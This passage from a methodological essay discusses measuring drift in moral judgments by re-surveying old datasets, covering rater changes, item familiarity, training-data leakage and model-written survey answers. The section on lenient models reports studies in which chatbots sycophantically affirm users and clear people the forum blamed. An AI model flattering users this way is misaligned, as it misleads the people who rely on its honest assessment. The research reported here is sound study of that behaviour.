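The new workers saved the criminal more often than the website visitors did in every version, by 15 to 26 points (each gap has a margin of error of about 6 points). For the ordinary man, the gaps were 6 to 15 points. In three of the six versions with a criminal, most workers saved the criminal while most website visitors saved the dog. If the archive had kept only majority labels, these three would look like reversals of moral opinion.

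Careless clicking on the website cannot explain those reversals. Random answers move a percentage towards 50, but they cannot move it from 63 to 37. Many visitors must have chosen the dog deliberately, though some may have been joking.

In another experiment, people chose between younger and older pedestrians. Across 24 comparisons, the workers ranged from 11 points less likely than the website visitors to save the younger side to 21 points more likely. The average gap was less than one point, which would have hidden the disagreement. The four largest gaps all came from dilemmas in which a child and an adult were crossing illegally. The workers seem to have cared less about jaywalking. In the dog dilemmas, too, crossing illegally reduced the share who saved the ordinary man by 8 points among workers and by 15 or 16 among visitors.

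The main website results appeared in 2018 and this study in 2019, so moral views had little time to change. However, the two differed in raters, pay, attention checks, number of dilemmas and software, and the study does not report its workers' ages or countries. The gaps therefore measure the combined effect of these differences. A new Moral Machine survey on Prolific would change most of the same things, so a 20-point difference from the old results would be weak evidence that moral views had drifted.

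Some of the website's figures may also be inaccurate measures of opinion. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 answers sacrificed four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent of answers sacrificed the humans. Chance could not explain this difference if the 649 answers were independent. A single visitor or a computer program may have answered repeatedly. A study that re-administered only that dilemma would appear to find a very large moral change.

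### Age, period and cohort

Even with perfectly representative samples, a change between waves can have three sources. An age effect comes with growing older. A period effect acts on people of all ages at a particular time, as a pandemic might. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

The following approval rates are invented.

| Age when asked | 2019 | 2026 |
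|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 67% |
| 32 | 53% | 60% |
| 39 | 46% | 53% |

Approval has risen by seven points at each age, and two explanations fit every number in the table. The first is that later generations are more approving and nobody has changed their mind. The people who were 25 in 2019 are 32 in 2026, and 60 percent of them approve in both years. The second is that getting seven years older lowers approval by seven points, while something that happened between 2019 and 2026 raised it by seven points for everyone.

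The difficulty is that birth year equals survey year minus age, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose approval follows this equation:

approval = constant + A × age + P × survey year + C × birth year

We can add any number to A and C, and subtract the same number from P, without changing any prediction. More survey waves would help reveal a sudden jump or a bend in the trend, but they could not separate steady trends in age, birth year and survey year without further assumptions. Following the same people, as an eight-year panel on moral dilemmas did, keeps each person's birth year fixed, but their age and the survey year advance together.

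Either explanation is enough to support a claim that the country's judgments have drifted. But if the cause is generational, approval should keep rising as older people die, whereas a period effect could fade or reverse.

### Recontact, matching and bridge samples

The most direct way to avoid a change of raters is to ask the original ones again. This keeps differences between people, recorded or not, from affecting the comparison, though changes in the raters' own lives still can. But few of the original raters may be available. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) cites an estimate that half of the site's workers leave within 12 to 18 months. At that rate, only 1 to 5 of the 100 workers who judged the 400 Social Chemistry rules would still be on the site in October 2026. With five raters, one person changing their answer to a question would move the percentage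 who gave that answer by 20 points.

Trained workers may stay longer than average, and the dataset's creators may have other ways to reach them, but the files that Galarnyk and colleagues used identify raters only by ID. People who have stayed on the site for more than six years are probably unusual, and they cannot represent anyone who has reached adulthood in that time.

Another approach is to match new raters to the old ones on every recorded trait. For Social Chemistry, this would mean recruiting 56 women for every 44 men, filling 62 percent of the places with people who have a bachelor's degree, and so on, then giving everyone similar training. Matching avoids the large weights that post-stratification sometimes needs, but like post-stratification, it doesn't account for differences that nobody recorded.

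The researcher also has to decide which ages to recruit. Raters who were 18 to 29 in early 2020 are now about 24 to 36. If the researcher recruits people who are 18 to 29 today, the comparison combines period and cohort effects. Recruiting people aged 24 to 36 follows the same generation, so the comparison combines period and age effects.

A researcher can measure the difference between platforms directly with a bridge sample, giving the same items, in the same form and on the same date, to people on the old platform and the new one. If the original raters came from Mechanical Turk, for example, the researcher would recruit one group there and another on the new platform.

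| Raters | Approval |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2020 | 70% |
| Mechanical Turk, today | 73% |
| Prolific, today | 78% |

The Prolific figure is 8 points higher than the archive figure. Based on the bridge, 5 of those points come from the platform and the other 3 may be drift. With 500 raters on each platform today, the 5-point platform difference has a margin of error of about 5 points.

For a single item, the Prolific answers cancel out of this calculation, and the remaining 3 points are the difference between the original and present-day Mechanical Turk answers. The bridge is more useful when a survey has many items. A researcher could ask some of them on both platforms, estimate the typical platform difference, and subtract it from the results for items asked only on Prolific. This works only if the difference is similar across items, but in the Moral Machine's age dilemmas the gap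 between the two groups varied by more than 30 points.

A bridge sample also uses today's Mechanical Turk workers as substitutes for those of 2020. If the site now has more careless workers, or different ones, that change will account for part of the remaining 3 points. The platform difference will also include any difference in how often raters on the two sites use language models.

The study by Cohen and colleagues is close to a model for such a study, because they tested people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific on the same two days. Since they collected their data, CloudResearch has begun to phase out one of the six services they compared, which suggests that researchers should not wait too long to run one.

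## Raters who have already seen the items

A new sample can match the original raters in age, sex and education and still differ from them because some of its members already know the questions. A regular reader of r/AmItheAsshole may remember an item taken from the forum, such as the story about the salesman. A person who takes paid surveys every day has probably answered several trolley problems. Remembering an item can change a rater's answer, and the direction of the change depends on what the rater remembers.

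### What a rater may remember

Some raters have judged the same item before, either for the same researcher or in another study. If they remember their answer, they may repeat it to be consistent, which makes their views look more stable than they are. The control group in Chen and colleagues' experiment judged a Reddit dilemma, chose a topic label for it and judged it again within a few minutes. Only 3.2 percent of verdicts changed, whereas 14 percent switched sides over a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. The two studies used different dilemmas, but memory of the first answer probably explains part of the gap. Few people would remember such an answer after six years, so this is mainly a problem for retests over days or weeks.

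Other raters have never seen the item but know the type of problem. Someone who has worked through a dozen trolley cases may have settled on a rule, such as saving the larger number, and may apply it without picturing the scene. In a Moral Machine survey, a rater who only counts lives ignores age, so a sample with many such raters would show a weaker preference for sparing the young.

A rater may also know how other people judged the item. This most likely pulls the rater's answer towards the majority view, which for a Reddit post is usually the archived verdict. The new answers then resemble the old ones more than they should, which hides drift. Suppose again that, among people new to the story, the share who blame the salesman has fallen from 80 percent to 60. If a fifth of the raters remember the forum's verdict, and half of those who would otherwise have disagreed go along with it, the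 survey will show 64 percent (60 + 0.2 × 40 × 0.5), and a real fall of 20 points will appear as 16.

Chen and colleagues report that in August 2026 the forum's page showed 2.8 million weekly visitors and 130,000 weekly contributions, so a rater who recognises a post is much more likely to have read other people's verdicts than to have given one.

### Learning how the forum voted

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people judged a Reddit dilemma before and after learning how the forum had split, how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, or both. The information each person saw was chosen at random, and participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale with each judgment.

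| What participants saw | Changed verdict or lost confidence | Changed verdict | Kept verdict and gained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| How the forum had split | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side had sounded | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out judgments that began at full confidence, since these could not rise.

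After participants saw how the forum had split, 27.3 percent of the judgments that matched the minority weakened (the verdict changed or confidence fell), compared with 7.9 percent of those that matched the majority. In the study's statistical model, the odds of weakening are about six times higher when 70 percent of commenters disagree with a participant than when 30 percent do. An exploratory analysis found no consistent relationship between the seriousness of a dilemma and how often judgments changed, so raters may be influenced by the crowd even on serious dilemmas.

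The difference between 15.9 and 5.3 percent is the effect of learning the split. It could have been just as large if the forum's verdicts had been a week old. The figures do not measure drift, because each participant gave their two answers minutes apart.

For a re-administration, the shift in the group's percentage matters more than the number of changed verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The published counts allow a rough estimate of that shift. In the group that saw only the split, 170 judgments weakened, and about 120 of those had matched the forum's minority. If the group's 95 changed verdicts divided in the same proportion, 67 moved towards the forum's majority and 28 moved away from it, which would have raised agreement with the forum by about 4 points across the 1,072 judgments.

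A rater who remembers an old thread might shift their verdict by more or less than these participants did. The shift could be smaller because memories fade. It could be larger because the participants had already given a verdict when they saw the forum's split, and people who know the forum's view before forming their own may follow it more readily.

### Whether first answers matched the forum

The published counts also allow a rough comparison of participants' first verdicts with the forum's. In the two groups that later saw how the forum had split, 57.6 percent of first verdicts matched the forum's majority (633 of 1,072 in one group and 608 of 1,084 in the other).

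This figure is low mainly because the study favoured divided posts. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the minority held 30 to 50 percent of the forum's verdicts. Agreement would probably be higher on more typical threads. A fairer benchmark is the agreement we would see if participants split on every dilemma exactly as the commenters did. The minority held 34 percent of verdicts on the average post, so that benchmark is about 66 percent.

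The remaining gap of about 8 points is too large to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error is a little over 2 points. But it could have several causes besides drift. About 39 percent of the participants lived in the United States and 24 percent in South Africa, and the forum's commenters may have come from a different mix of countries. The commenters could also read one another's verdicts, while the participants judged alone. If seeing the forum's split raises agreement by about 4 points, this difference could account for half of the gap.

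The rate of agreement with the majority also does not show whether participants were harsher or more lenient than the forum, since either would lead them to disagree with it on some posts. The study's data are public, so a researcher could compare the share of participants who blamed the poster on each dilemma with the forum's share. The effect of familiarity on participants' first answers would remain unknown, because the published survey procedure includes no question about whether they recognised the posts.

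### A second round of similar problems

Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017) gave 60 students at the University of Padova two sets of moral problems, one at 9 am and the other at 5 pm the same day, in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*. Each set had 12 sacrificial dilemmas and 8 everyday temptations, such as lying or stealing for personal gain. Forty of the students napped between the sessions, because the researchers wanted to know whether sleep affects moral decisions.

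The students rated how acceptable each sacrifice was from 0 to 7, and they generally gave slightly lower ratings in the afternoon, whether or not they had slept. The researchers divided the students into three groups by how they had slept, and the dilemmas into two types. Average ratings fell by 0.1 to 0.65 points in five of the six combinations and rose by 0.7 in the other. The students' choices about whether to make the sacrifice did not change, but on the everyday problems, the share of wrongs they said they would commit rose from about 38 to 48 percent.

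The two sets contained different but closely matched problems, so no student judged the same problem twice, and some students received the sets in the opposite order. Any effect of repetition must therefore have come from seeing the same type of problem again. Cellini and colleagues suggest that students may have learned the structure the dilemmas share and used their earlier decisions as a reference point. Small dishonesties may also have seemed less serious compared with so many killings, or the students may have thought the problems over during the day.

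An effect of repetition is plausible but unproven, because every student did the second round in the afternoon and the time of day could also explain the changes. The results are also a reason not to apply a standard correction for experience, since the students became stricter about sacrifices but more willing to lie or steal.

Researchers can test for practice effects in a new survey by showing each rater the items in random order. If raters judge the same story differently when it comes tenth than when it comes first, practice within the survey has affected their judgments, and practice in earlier surveys may have done so too. Researchers can also analyse each rater's first item separately, though this discards most of the answers.

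### Experienced crowd workers

Psychologists call participants who already know a study's materials or methods "non-naïve". Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, show that crowd workers are likely to take part in several related experiments. Meyers, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples*, write that such experience can reduce measured effect sizes and that Mechanical Turk's workforce is particularly vulnerable to this problem. These findings concern experiments in general, so applying them to moral items involves some guesswork.

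An effect size is often the difference between answers to two versions of a task, such as pulling a lever and pushing a bystander, and the Moral Machine's AMCEs are effect sizes too. Suppose people new to such dilemmas still show the worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, but a fifth of today's raters have seen such dilemmas before and show an AMCE half as large. The AMCE in the new survey would be 0.44. The apparent decline of 0.05 is slightly more than the margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people, so a researcher could report that the preference for the young had weakened when only the raters' experience had changed.

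A reduced effect size does not predict whether a plain percentage, such as the share who blame the salesman, will go up or down. That depends on whether the new raters are more or less experienced than the original ones, who were not always beginners. The workers who rated the 400 Social Chemistry rules judged about 200 each, so a new rater who judges ten will have had much less practice with the task.

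Researchers can bar participants in their own earlier studies, as Chen and colleagues did with their pilot participants. This doesn't exclude people who saw the items in another laboratory's survey or on Reddit. Meyers and colleagues say that the usual remedies tend to take a lot of time and money and work only some of the time.

### Asking raters what they recognise

The simplest remedy is to ask raters whether they have seen the item before. This question should come after the judgment, because asking first would encourage people to recall the thread or search for it. If raters judge several items, all the recognition questions should come at the end of the survey, because raters will start looking for familiar stories after the first one.

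The survey should ask separately whether the rater has read the story before, has judged it in another study, and has seen what other people thought of it. It should also promise that these answers will not affect payment, since raters may otherwise hide that they know the story.

These answers are unreliable because some raters will have forgotten a thread that influenced them, and others will claim to recognise a story because it resembles one they know. Such resemblances are common among stories about weddings and roommates. The researcher can estimate the rate of false recognition by mixing in a few newly written stories that nobody could have seen. If 5 percent of raters claim to recognise the new stories and 8 percent claim to recognise an old one, probably only about 3 percent have seen the old one.

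The researcher can then add a term to the mixed-effects model described earlier, with p now standing for the chance that a rater blames the person in the story:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = earlier terms + f × known

Here *known* is 0 if the rater does not recognise the post. If the rater does recognise it, *known* is 1 if the forum blamed the post's author and −1 if the forum cleared them. A positive *f* means that raters who recognise a post lean towards the forum's verdict. The archived verdict is better for this coding than the rater's memory of it, because people may wrongly remember the forum as agreeing with them.

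This estimate still mixes the effect of having read a thread with other differences between people who read the forum and people who don't. An experiment like that of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by showing the forum's split to randomly chosen raters. The researcher can then estimate how much familiarity changes the overall result by multiplying the effect of seeing the split by the share of raters who already know the thread. If knowing the split moves agreement by 4 points and 10 percent of raters know it, familiarity changes the overall result by 0.4 points. Familiarity would then be a minor problem for most Reddit posts, though perhaps not for a few famous ones.

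### Why excluding recognisers can bias the sample

Removing everyone who recognises an item can bias the results, because those people are not a random part of the sample. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters are regular readers of the forum, and 80 percent of them blame the salesman, whether or not they have read the story before. If 60 percent of the other 800 raters blame him, then 64 percent of the whole sample does.

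If 150 of the regular readers recognise the story and the researcher removes them, the figure falls to about 61 percent. Familiarity has no effect on anyone's answer in this example, so the exclusion alone causes the 3-point fall. It also makes the new sample less like the original raters, who were all forum users.

Excluding raters who remember an item will bias some items more than others. It removes many forum readers from the sample for a popular thread but few from the sample for an obscure one, so differences between the two threads' ratings would partly reflect who rated them. People may also be more likely to remember a story that made them angry, in which case excluding those who remember it would remove some of its harshest judges.

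The researcher could ask everyone how often they read the forum, then give more weight to the regular readers who remain. In the example, each of the 50 would count as four people. But regular readers who missed the salesman story may have joined the forum later than those who saw it, and may judge differently.

Chandler and colleagues argue that researchers who use crowd workers are too quick to exclude people. In a re-administration, it is sensible to keep raters who recognise the items in the main analysis, report the result without them too, and set the inclusion rules for both analyses before collecting any answers. If the two results differ greatly, the researcher will need to determine whether familiarity with the items or the change in the sample's makeup is responsible.

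### Choosing or writing less familiar items

Another approach is to choose items that few people have seen. The 135 Reddit dilemmas have between 51 and 3,950 archived verdicts each, with a median of 215. Posts with fewer comments have probably had fewer readers, but they also provide a less precise baseline. If 70 percent of 60 commenters blamed the poster, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 2 points for 2,000 commenters, even if the commenters judged independently. Obscure posts may also describe duller or more clear-cut quarrels than popular ones, so results from them might not apply to the rest.

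Few people will have seen the short ETHICS items or the Social Chemistry rules outside research, because crowd workers wrote them for the datasets. The Moral Machine generates its dilemmas randomly, so a rater is unlikely to have judged exactly the same one before, but many people will know this type of dilemma.

A researcher can also write parallel items, which keep the moral structure of an old item but change the story. In a parallel to the salesman story, the narrator might shut the door on someone collecting signatures for a petition. Nobody could remember the forum's verdict on this new story. (New versions also help when a language model has memorised the original, which is a separate problem.)

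Changing the story can change the moral question. A petitioner wants a signature rather than money, so people may think he deserves more patience. The archive also contains no verdicts on the petitioner, so the new answers cannot be compared directly with the archived ones.

The two versions are more useful together. The researcher randomly assigns each rater to one version and, at the end, shows everyone the original title and asks whether they had seen that post before the survey. The percentages in this table are invented.

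| | Blame the salesman, original story | Blame the petitioner, parallel story |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who do not know the original | 70% | 66% |
| Raters who know the original | 82% | 72% |

The 4-point difference among raters who do not know the original comes from the stories themselves. The difference is 10 points among raters who know it, so familiarity appears to have added 6. This calculation allows for forum readers being harsher in general, because it compares them with one another. It assumes that they don't carry the old verdict over to the new story, which they might do if they notice the resemblance.

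The method needs many raters who know the original. With 100 of them and 400 other raters reading each version, the margin of error on the 6-point estimate is about 13 points, so a researcher would have to write parallels for many items and average the results. Even then, parallel items cannot remove familiarity with the type of problem. The students in Padova saw new stories in the afternoon, and their answers still changed.

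## Items in model training data and answers written by models

A rater who has never come across an item can still submit a verdict from the archive if a language model supplies the answer. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of public text, and the old moral datasets have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on both the salesman story and the forum's verdicts on it.

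### From the archive to a new answer

Leakage is the presence of an item in a model's training data, with or without its archived answer. For the salesman story, the path from leakage to a misleading survey result would look like this:

1. The story and its seven verdicts become public, first as a Reddit thread and then as part of Scruples.
2. A developer gathers text to train a language model, and the text includes the thread, the dataset or both.
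3. Training adjusts the model to predict that text. The model may afterwards reproduce parts of the story, give the forum's verdict on it, or just be more likely to condemn people who shut doors on salesmen.
4. Years later, a rater pastes the survey question into a chatbot and copies its verdict. Or the rater has an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, complete the whole survey.
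5. The survey software stores the verdict as the judgment of a person in 2026.

Delphi's builders deliberately trained it on these datasets, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* lists 13,322 training examples from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS alone. Items from these datasets have probably also leaked into the training data of commercial chatbots, but this is hard to confirm because developers rarely publish a full list of that data.

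Because the datasets share Reddit posts, the same dispute can enter a model's training data through several of them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, identifies another such dataset, Moral Stories, which builds on Social Chemistry. A developer who removed Scruples from the training data might still leave the title of the salesman post in one of the other datasets.

Leakage alone does not change the answers of raters who work without a model, even if every chatbot has memorised the salesman story. Years of chatbot advice might change raters' own views, but that counts as drift. A model that was never trained on the story can still answer for a rater, and the survey then loses that rater's judgment.

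### How far model-assisted answers move a result

Suppose that models supply a share m of the answers to an item. Then:

observed approval = (1 − m) × human approval + m × model approval

If human approval of an action has fallen from 70 to 60 percent since the original survey, but models write a fifth of the new answers (m = 0.2) and approve at the old rate, the new survey will show 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 percent. The measured fall is 8 points instead of 10, which understates the change by a fifth. Whenever models reproduce the archived percentage exactly, the survey understates the change by the fraction m.

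Models can come close to the old answers without having seen them in training. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, asked seven models for verdicts on 10,826 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 because, as far as they could tell, these were too recent to be in the models' training data. The models' combined verdicts came close to the forum's consensus.

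Individual models often disagreed with each other, however. In one post, a woman refused to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety, and told her to go into the shop herself. Two models blamed the poster, two cleared her, two blamed nobody and one blamed both sisters. These models are old now, but the example suggests that a survey's result could depend on which chatbot its raters used.

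### When models are more lenient than people

Model answers can also differ from the human answers in both waves and so create an apparent change. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's actions and self-image. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models answered in 51 percent of cases that the author was not at fault.

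Suppose that 90 percent of people blamed the people who wrote such posts in the original survey and still do today. If 49 percent of model-written answers blame them, and m, the share of answers written by models, is 0.2, the blame rate in the new survey will be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 49, or about 82 percent. An analyst would report that people had become more lenient by 8 points, although the rate among people had not changed.

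Because Cheng and colleagues used only posts that the forum had condemned, even random errors by a model would look like leniency. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, avoided this problem by including posts that the forum had cleared. They left out contested cases and asked five models to act as impartial evaluators. The models' majority verdict cleared 36.0 percent of the posters the forum had blamed but blamed only 9.9 percent of those it had cleared, a difference that random error would not produce.

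In an average, posts where only the models blamed the author partly cancel posts where only the forum did. Among the posts on which the models reached a majority, the forum blamed the author in 53 percent and the models in 39 percent. If the forum had blamed the author in only 22 percent and the models' error rates had stayed the same, the models would also have blamed 22 percent, but they would have disagreed with the forum on about 16 percent of posts. A researcher who finds that models and the archive agree on average should still check individual items.

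Reddit is also the wrong comparison because the formula needs the gap between models and the people who take the new survey, who may be more lenient or harsher than the forum's users. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a widely used set of sycophancy measures, cites earlier work showing that the forum finds a disproportionate number of posters not at fault, but it also cites critics who consider the forum's users too harsh.

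A model's answer also depends on how the rater asks the question. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that condemned an action when evaluating it independently often left that judgment out of their replies to the user. A rater who pastes in only a first-person story may look like its author and get a gentler verdict than one who pastes in the whole survey question. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that social sycophancy also varies with how people access a model, so a researcher's own test may not reproduce what raters see.

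Some published figures on sycophancy don't belong in the formula, which needs only the verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows that common measures, such as whether a reply validates the user or softens its criticism, partly measure a receptive tone, and a tactful reply can still blame the poster. Verdicts can also be misleading. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that models at the earliest stage of training almost always gave the same label whatever the post was about, so their apparent leniency or harshness was only a preference for one label.

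The most direct way to estimate model approval is to give the survey items, with the same instructions and answer options, to the chatbots that raters are most likely to use. The researcher should repeat each item many times, and should do this during the same weeks as the survey because developers keep updating their models.

### How often raters use models

The first estimates of how often online participants use language models came from writing tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 161 Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts, and a classifier attributed about a third of the summaries to language models. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a later study in which about a third of online survey takers said they had used such tools to answer questions. Both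 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Automatic detection of AI-written text was also unreliable. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used four models to identify AI-written answers in surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The models flagged an average of 6 to 42 percent of the answers from 2021, depending on the model, and nearly all of these must have been false alarms. They flagged 31 to 56 percent of the later answers, so AI use had probably grown, but these rates did not directly measure how much AI was used.

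More recent studies record how participants behave while they answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave US participants a five-minute survey about drones with written and multiple-choice questions. They identified suspected model use mainly from records of copying and pasting, and from participants' admissions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 people with the text they submitted, to check whether those keystrokes could have produced it.

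Two other studies looked for automated respondents that complete whole surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and checked for signs of an automated browser. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used tests that separated known humans from three AI agents.

| Study | Date | Platform | What the study counted | Share flagged |
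|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | People with at least one written answer apparently from a model | 8% of 50 |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | The same | 83.7% of 49 |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | People who submitted text they apparently had not typed | About 9% of 928 |
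| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Released April 2026 | Mechanical Turk | Automated respondents | 11–16% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Released April 2026 | Nine other platforms | Automated respondents | 1% or less |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Not stated | Seven platforms | People who failed tests for AI agents | 6–41% |

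The two Prolific figures for written answers agree well, though the smaller study's figure is based on four people and is compatible with a true rate of 2 to 19 percent. The larger study found 9 percent despite measures to deter cheating. Its count also includes people who got answers from a source other than a chatbot, such as another person.

Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk is so high that it may not describe ordinary workers using chatbots. About 41 percent of participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together, or one person may have used several accounts.

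Studies of automated respondents are harder to reconcile. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the ten-platform study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to collaborate on the study, objected that outsiders cannot verify its claims because Prolific has not released the tool to them.

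Even the cases it flagged on Mechanical Turk were probably not chatbots. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor understanding of the questions, whereas AI agents that the researchers tried on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that the flagged cases looked more like the simple scripted bots that have been a problem in online surveys for years. Such bots add random clicks to a moral survey rather than a model's judgments.

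The competing estimate of 6 to 41 percent is well above the 2.4 percent of people who failed the same tests in person. Some of the gap may come from careless humans, since people probably pay more attention in front of a researcher. In both studies, the platform makes a large difference.

### Why the rates may not apply to moral verdicts

Raters would answer most re-administered items with a click rather than a written paragraph. Chen and colleagues, for instance, made the written explanation optional. Using a chatbot saves very little effort on a click compared with a paragraph, so the share of verdicts that come from models could be well below 8 or 9 percent. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* describes tasks with a lot of writing as having the highest risk.

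One result from Xu and Malkin supports this. Their survey included a multiple-choice question testing whether participants had understood a paragraph. All the chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67.4 percent of suspected model users did, compared with 90.9 percent of everyone else. If the suspected users had passed every question to a chatbot, they should have done better than the others. Many of them probably used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest without much care.

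Raters may also use models for judgments that require only a click. A Reddit story can run to several hundred words, and a rater might use a model to avoid reading it. Studies that rely on written answers would miss this, because a click leaves no text to inspect. Automated agents also answer every type of question. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted that model use would spread to multiple-choice tasks but did not measure it.

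The table shows what would happen if Xu and Malkin's rates did carry over in full to the two examples above.

| | No model answers | 8% model answers, as on Prolific | 84% model answers, as on Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval has fallen from 70% to 60%, and models repeat 70% | 60% | 61% | 68% |
| Blame has stayed at 90%, and models blame 49% of the time | 90% | 87% | 56% |

At the Prolific rate, the errors are 1 and 3 points, which would matter for an average over many items but not much for one item with 50 archived answers. At the Mechanical Turk rate, the survey would mostly measure models' answers. This is a serious problem for a bridge sample between the two platforms because, in the second row, the sample would show a 31-point difference between groups of people who agree completely.

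Only answers in which a model influenced the verdict belong in m. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) distinguish partial use of a model, such as translating a question or polishing an explanation, from having it complete the whole study. A rater who asks a chatbot to translate the salesman story and then decides alone has still given a human judgment, although the translation might affect it.

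Rilla and colleagues also describe a third effect, in which people behave differently because they expect models to be present in a study. The mixture formula does not cover this effect, since the answers are still the raters' own.

### Testing for leakage

A researcher who only wants to correct a survey does not need to know whether a model memorised a verdict or worked it out, because the formula works the same way in both cases. Leakage matters when a researcher wants to know whether the model's agreement with the archive is independent evidence about what people think, or to predict whether rewording an item will change the model's answer.

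One test for leakage is text completion, in which the researcher gives the model the first half of an item and checks whether it produces the second half word for word. An exact match on a long, unusual passage is strong evidence of leakage. A match on a short rule is weaker evidence, because a model could guess how "It's rude to run the blender at" continues without having seen it. A failed match is little evidence against leakage, since a model can learn a story's gist or verdict without being able to reproduce the text.

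Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, ran tests of this kind on 21 models and four psychological questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked it to write out the item, and scored how close its answer was in meaning to the real one. The average score was 0.31, and a general description of the trait the item measures scored 0.32, so the typical model showed no sign of knowing the specific items. GPT-5 scored 0.56, which is harder to explain unless the items were in its training data.

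The researchers also removed the most informative word from each item and asked the models to fill it in. The models recovered the word 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. No model is known to be free of leakage, so the researchers had no baseline for how often a model could guess the word without having seen the item.

The models did best at matching items to the traits they measure, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Han and colleagues treat this as a sign of contamination too, but it is weak evidence, because a model that understands English could tell that a question about cruelty concerns harm without having seen the questionnaire.

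A second approach uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words. A model tends to find text more predictable if it processed that text in training. For an item with T words, the usual measure is:

average log-probability = (1 / T) × Σ log P(word t | the words before it)

The researcher compares the probability a model gives the original item with the probabilities it gives new paraphrases. If the model gives each word of a ten-word rule a probability of 0.25, and each word of a ten-word paraphrase a probability of 0.20, the original is about nine times as probable. A consistent advantage for the originals across hundreds of items would suggest that they had leaked into the training data. An advantage on a single item means little, because the original may be the more natural wording. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.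 It can also miss leaked items, because a model may have processed an item once without any measurable effect.

The third approach compares archived items with unpublished ones. The researcher writes new items in the same style, collects human answers to both sets, and checks whether the model agrees with people more often on the archived ones. Suppose it agrees with the majority on 95 percent of 200 archived items and 85 percent of 200 new ones. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new items might be harder or more ambiguous, and the researcher can rule this out only if people found both sets equally clear.

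Researchers can use recent posts in place of unpublished items. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did so to avoid leakage rather than to measure it. But such posts do not stay unseen for long, and any model trained since 2023 may have processed the posts in their study.

Low accuracy is not a substitute for any of these tests. To limit contamination, *CLASH* (2025), a set of high-stakes dilemmas, took material from websites on which GPT-4o scored below 60 percent for at least one type of question. This selects difficult material, but a model could have been trained on every page of a website and still answer badly.

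All three approaches can also miss an archived judgment that has leaked under different wording. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes giving a language model an action from Social Chemistry and its archived judgment, then asking for a short new scenario with the same judgment. If scenarios like these reach the training data of later models, they will carry the old judgment, but a search for the original sentence would not find them.

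A single search found no published test of this kind on ETHICS, Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 or the Moral Machine. Such tests may exist, but for now it is not known whether today's chatbots have memorised these items. Models are probably least likely to have memorised answers to the Moral Machine's random dilemmas, though they may well have learned its published results.

### Safeguards

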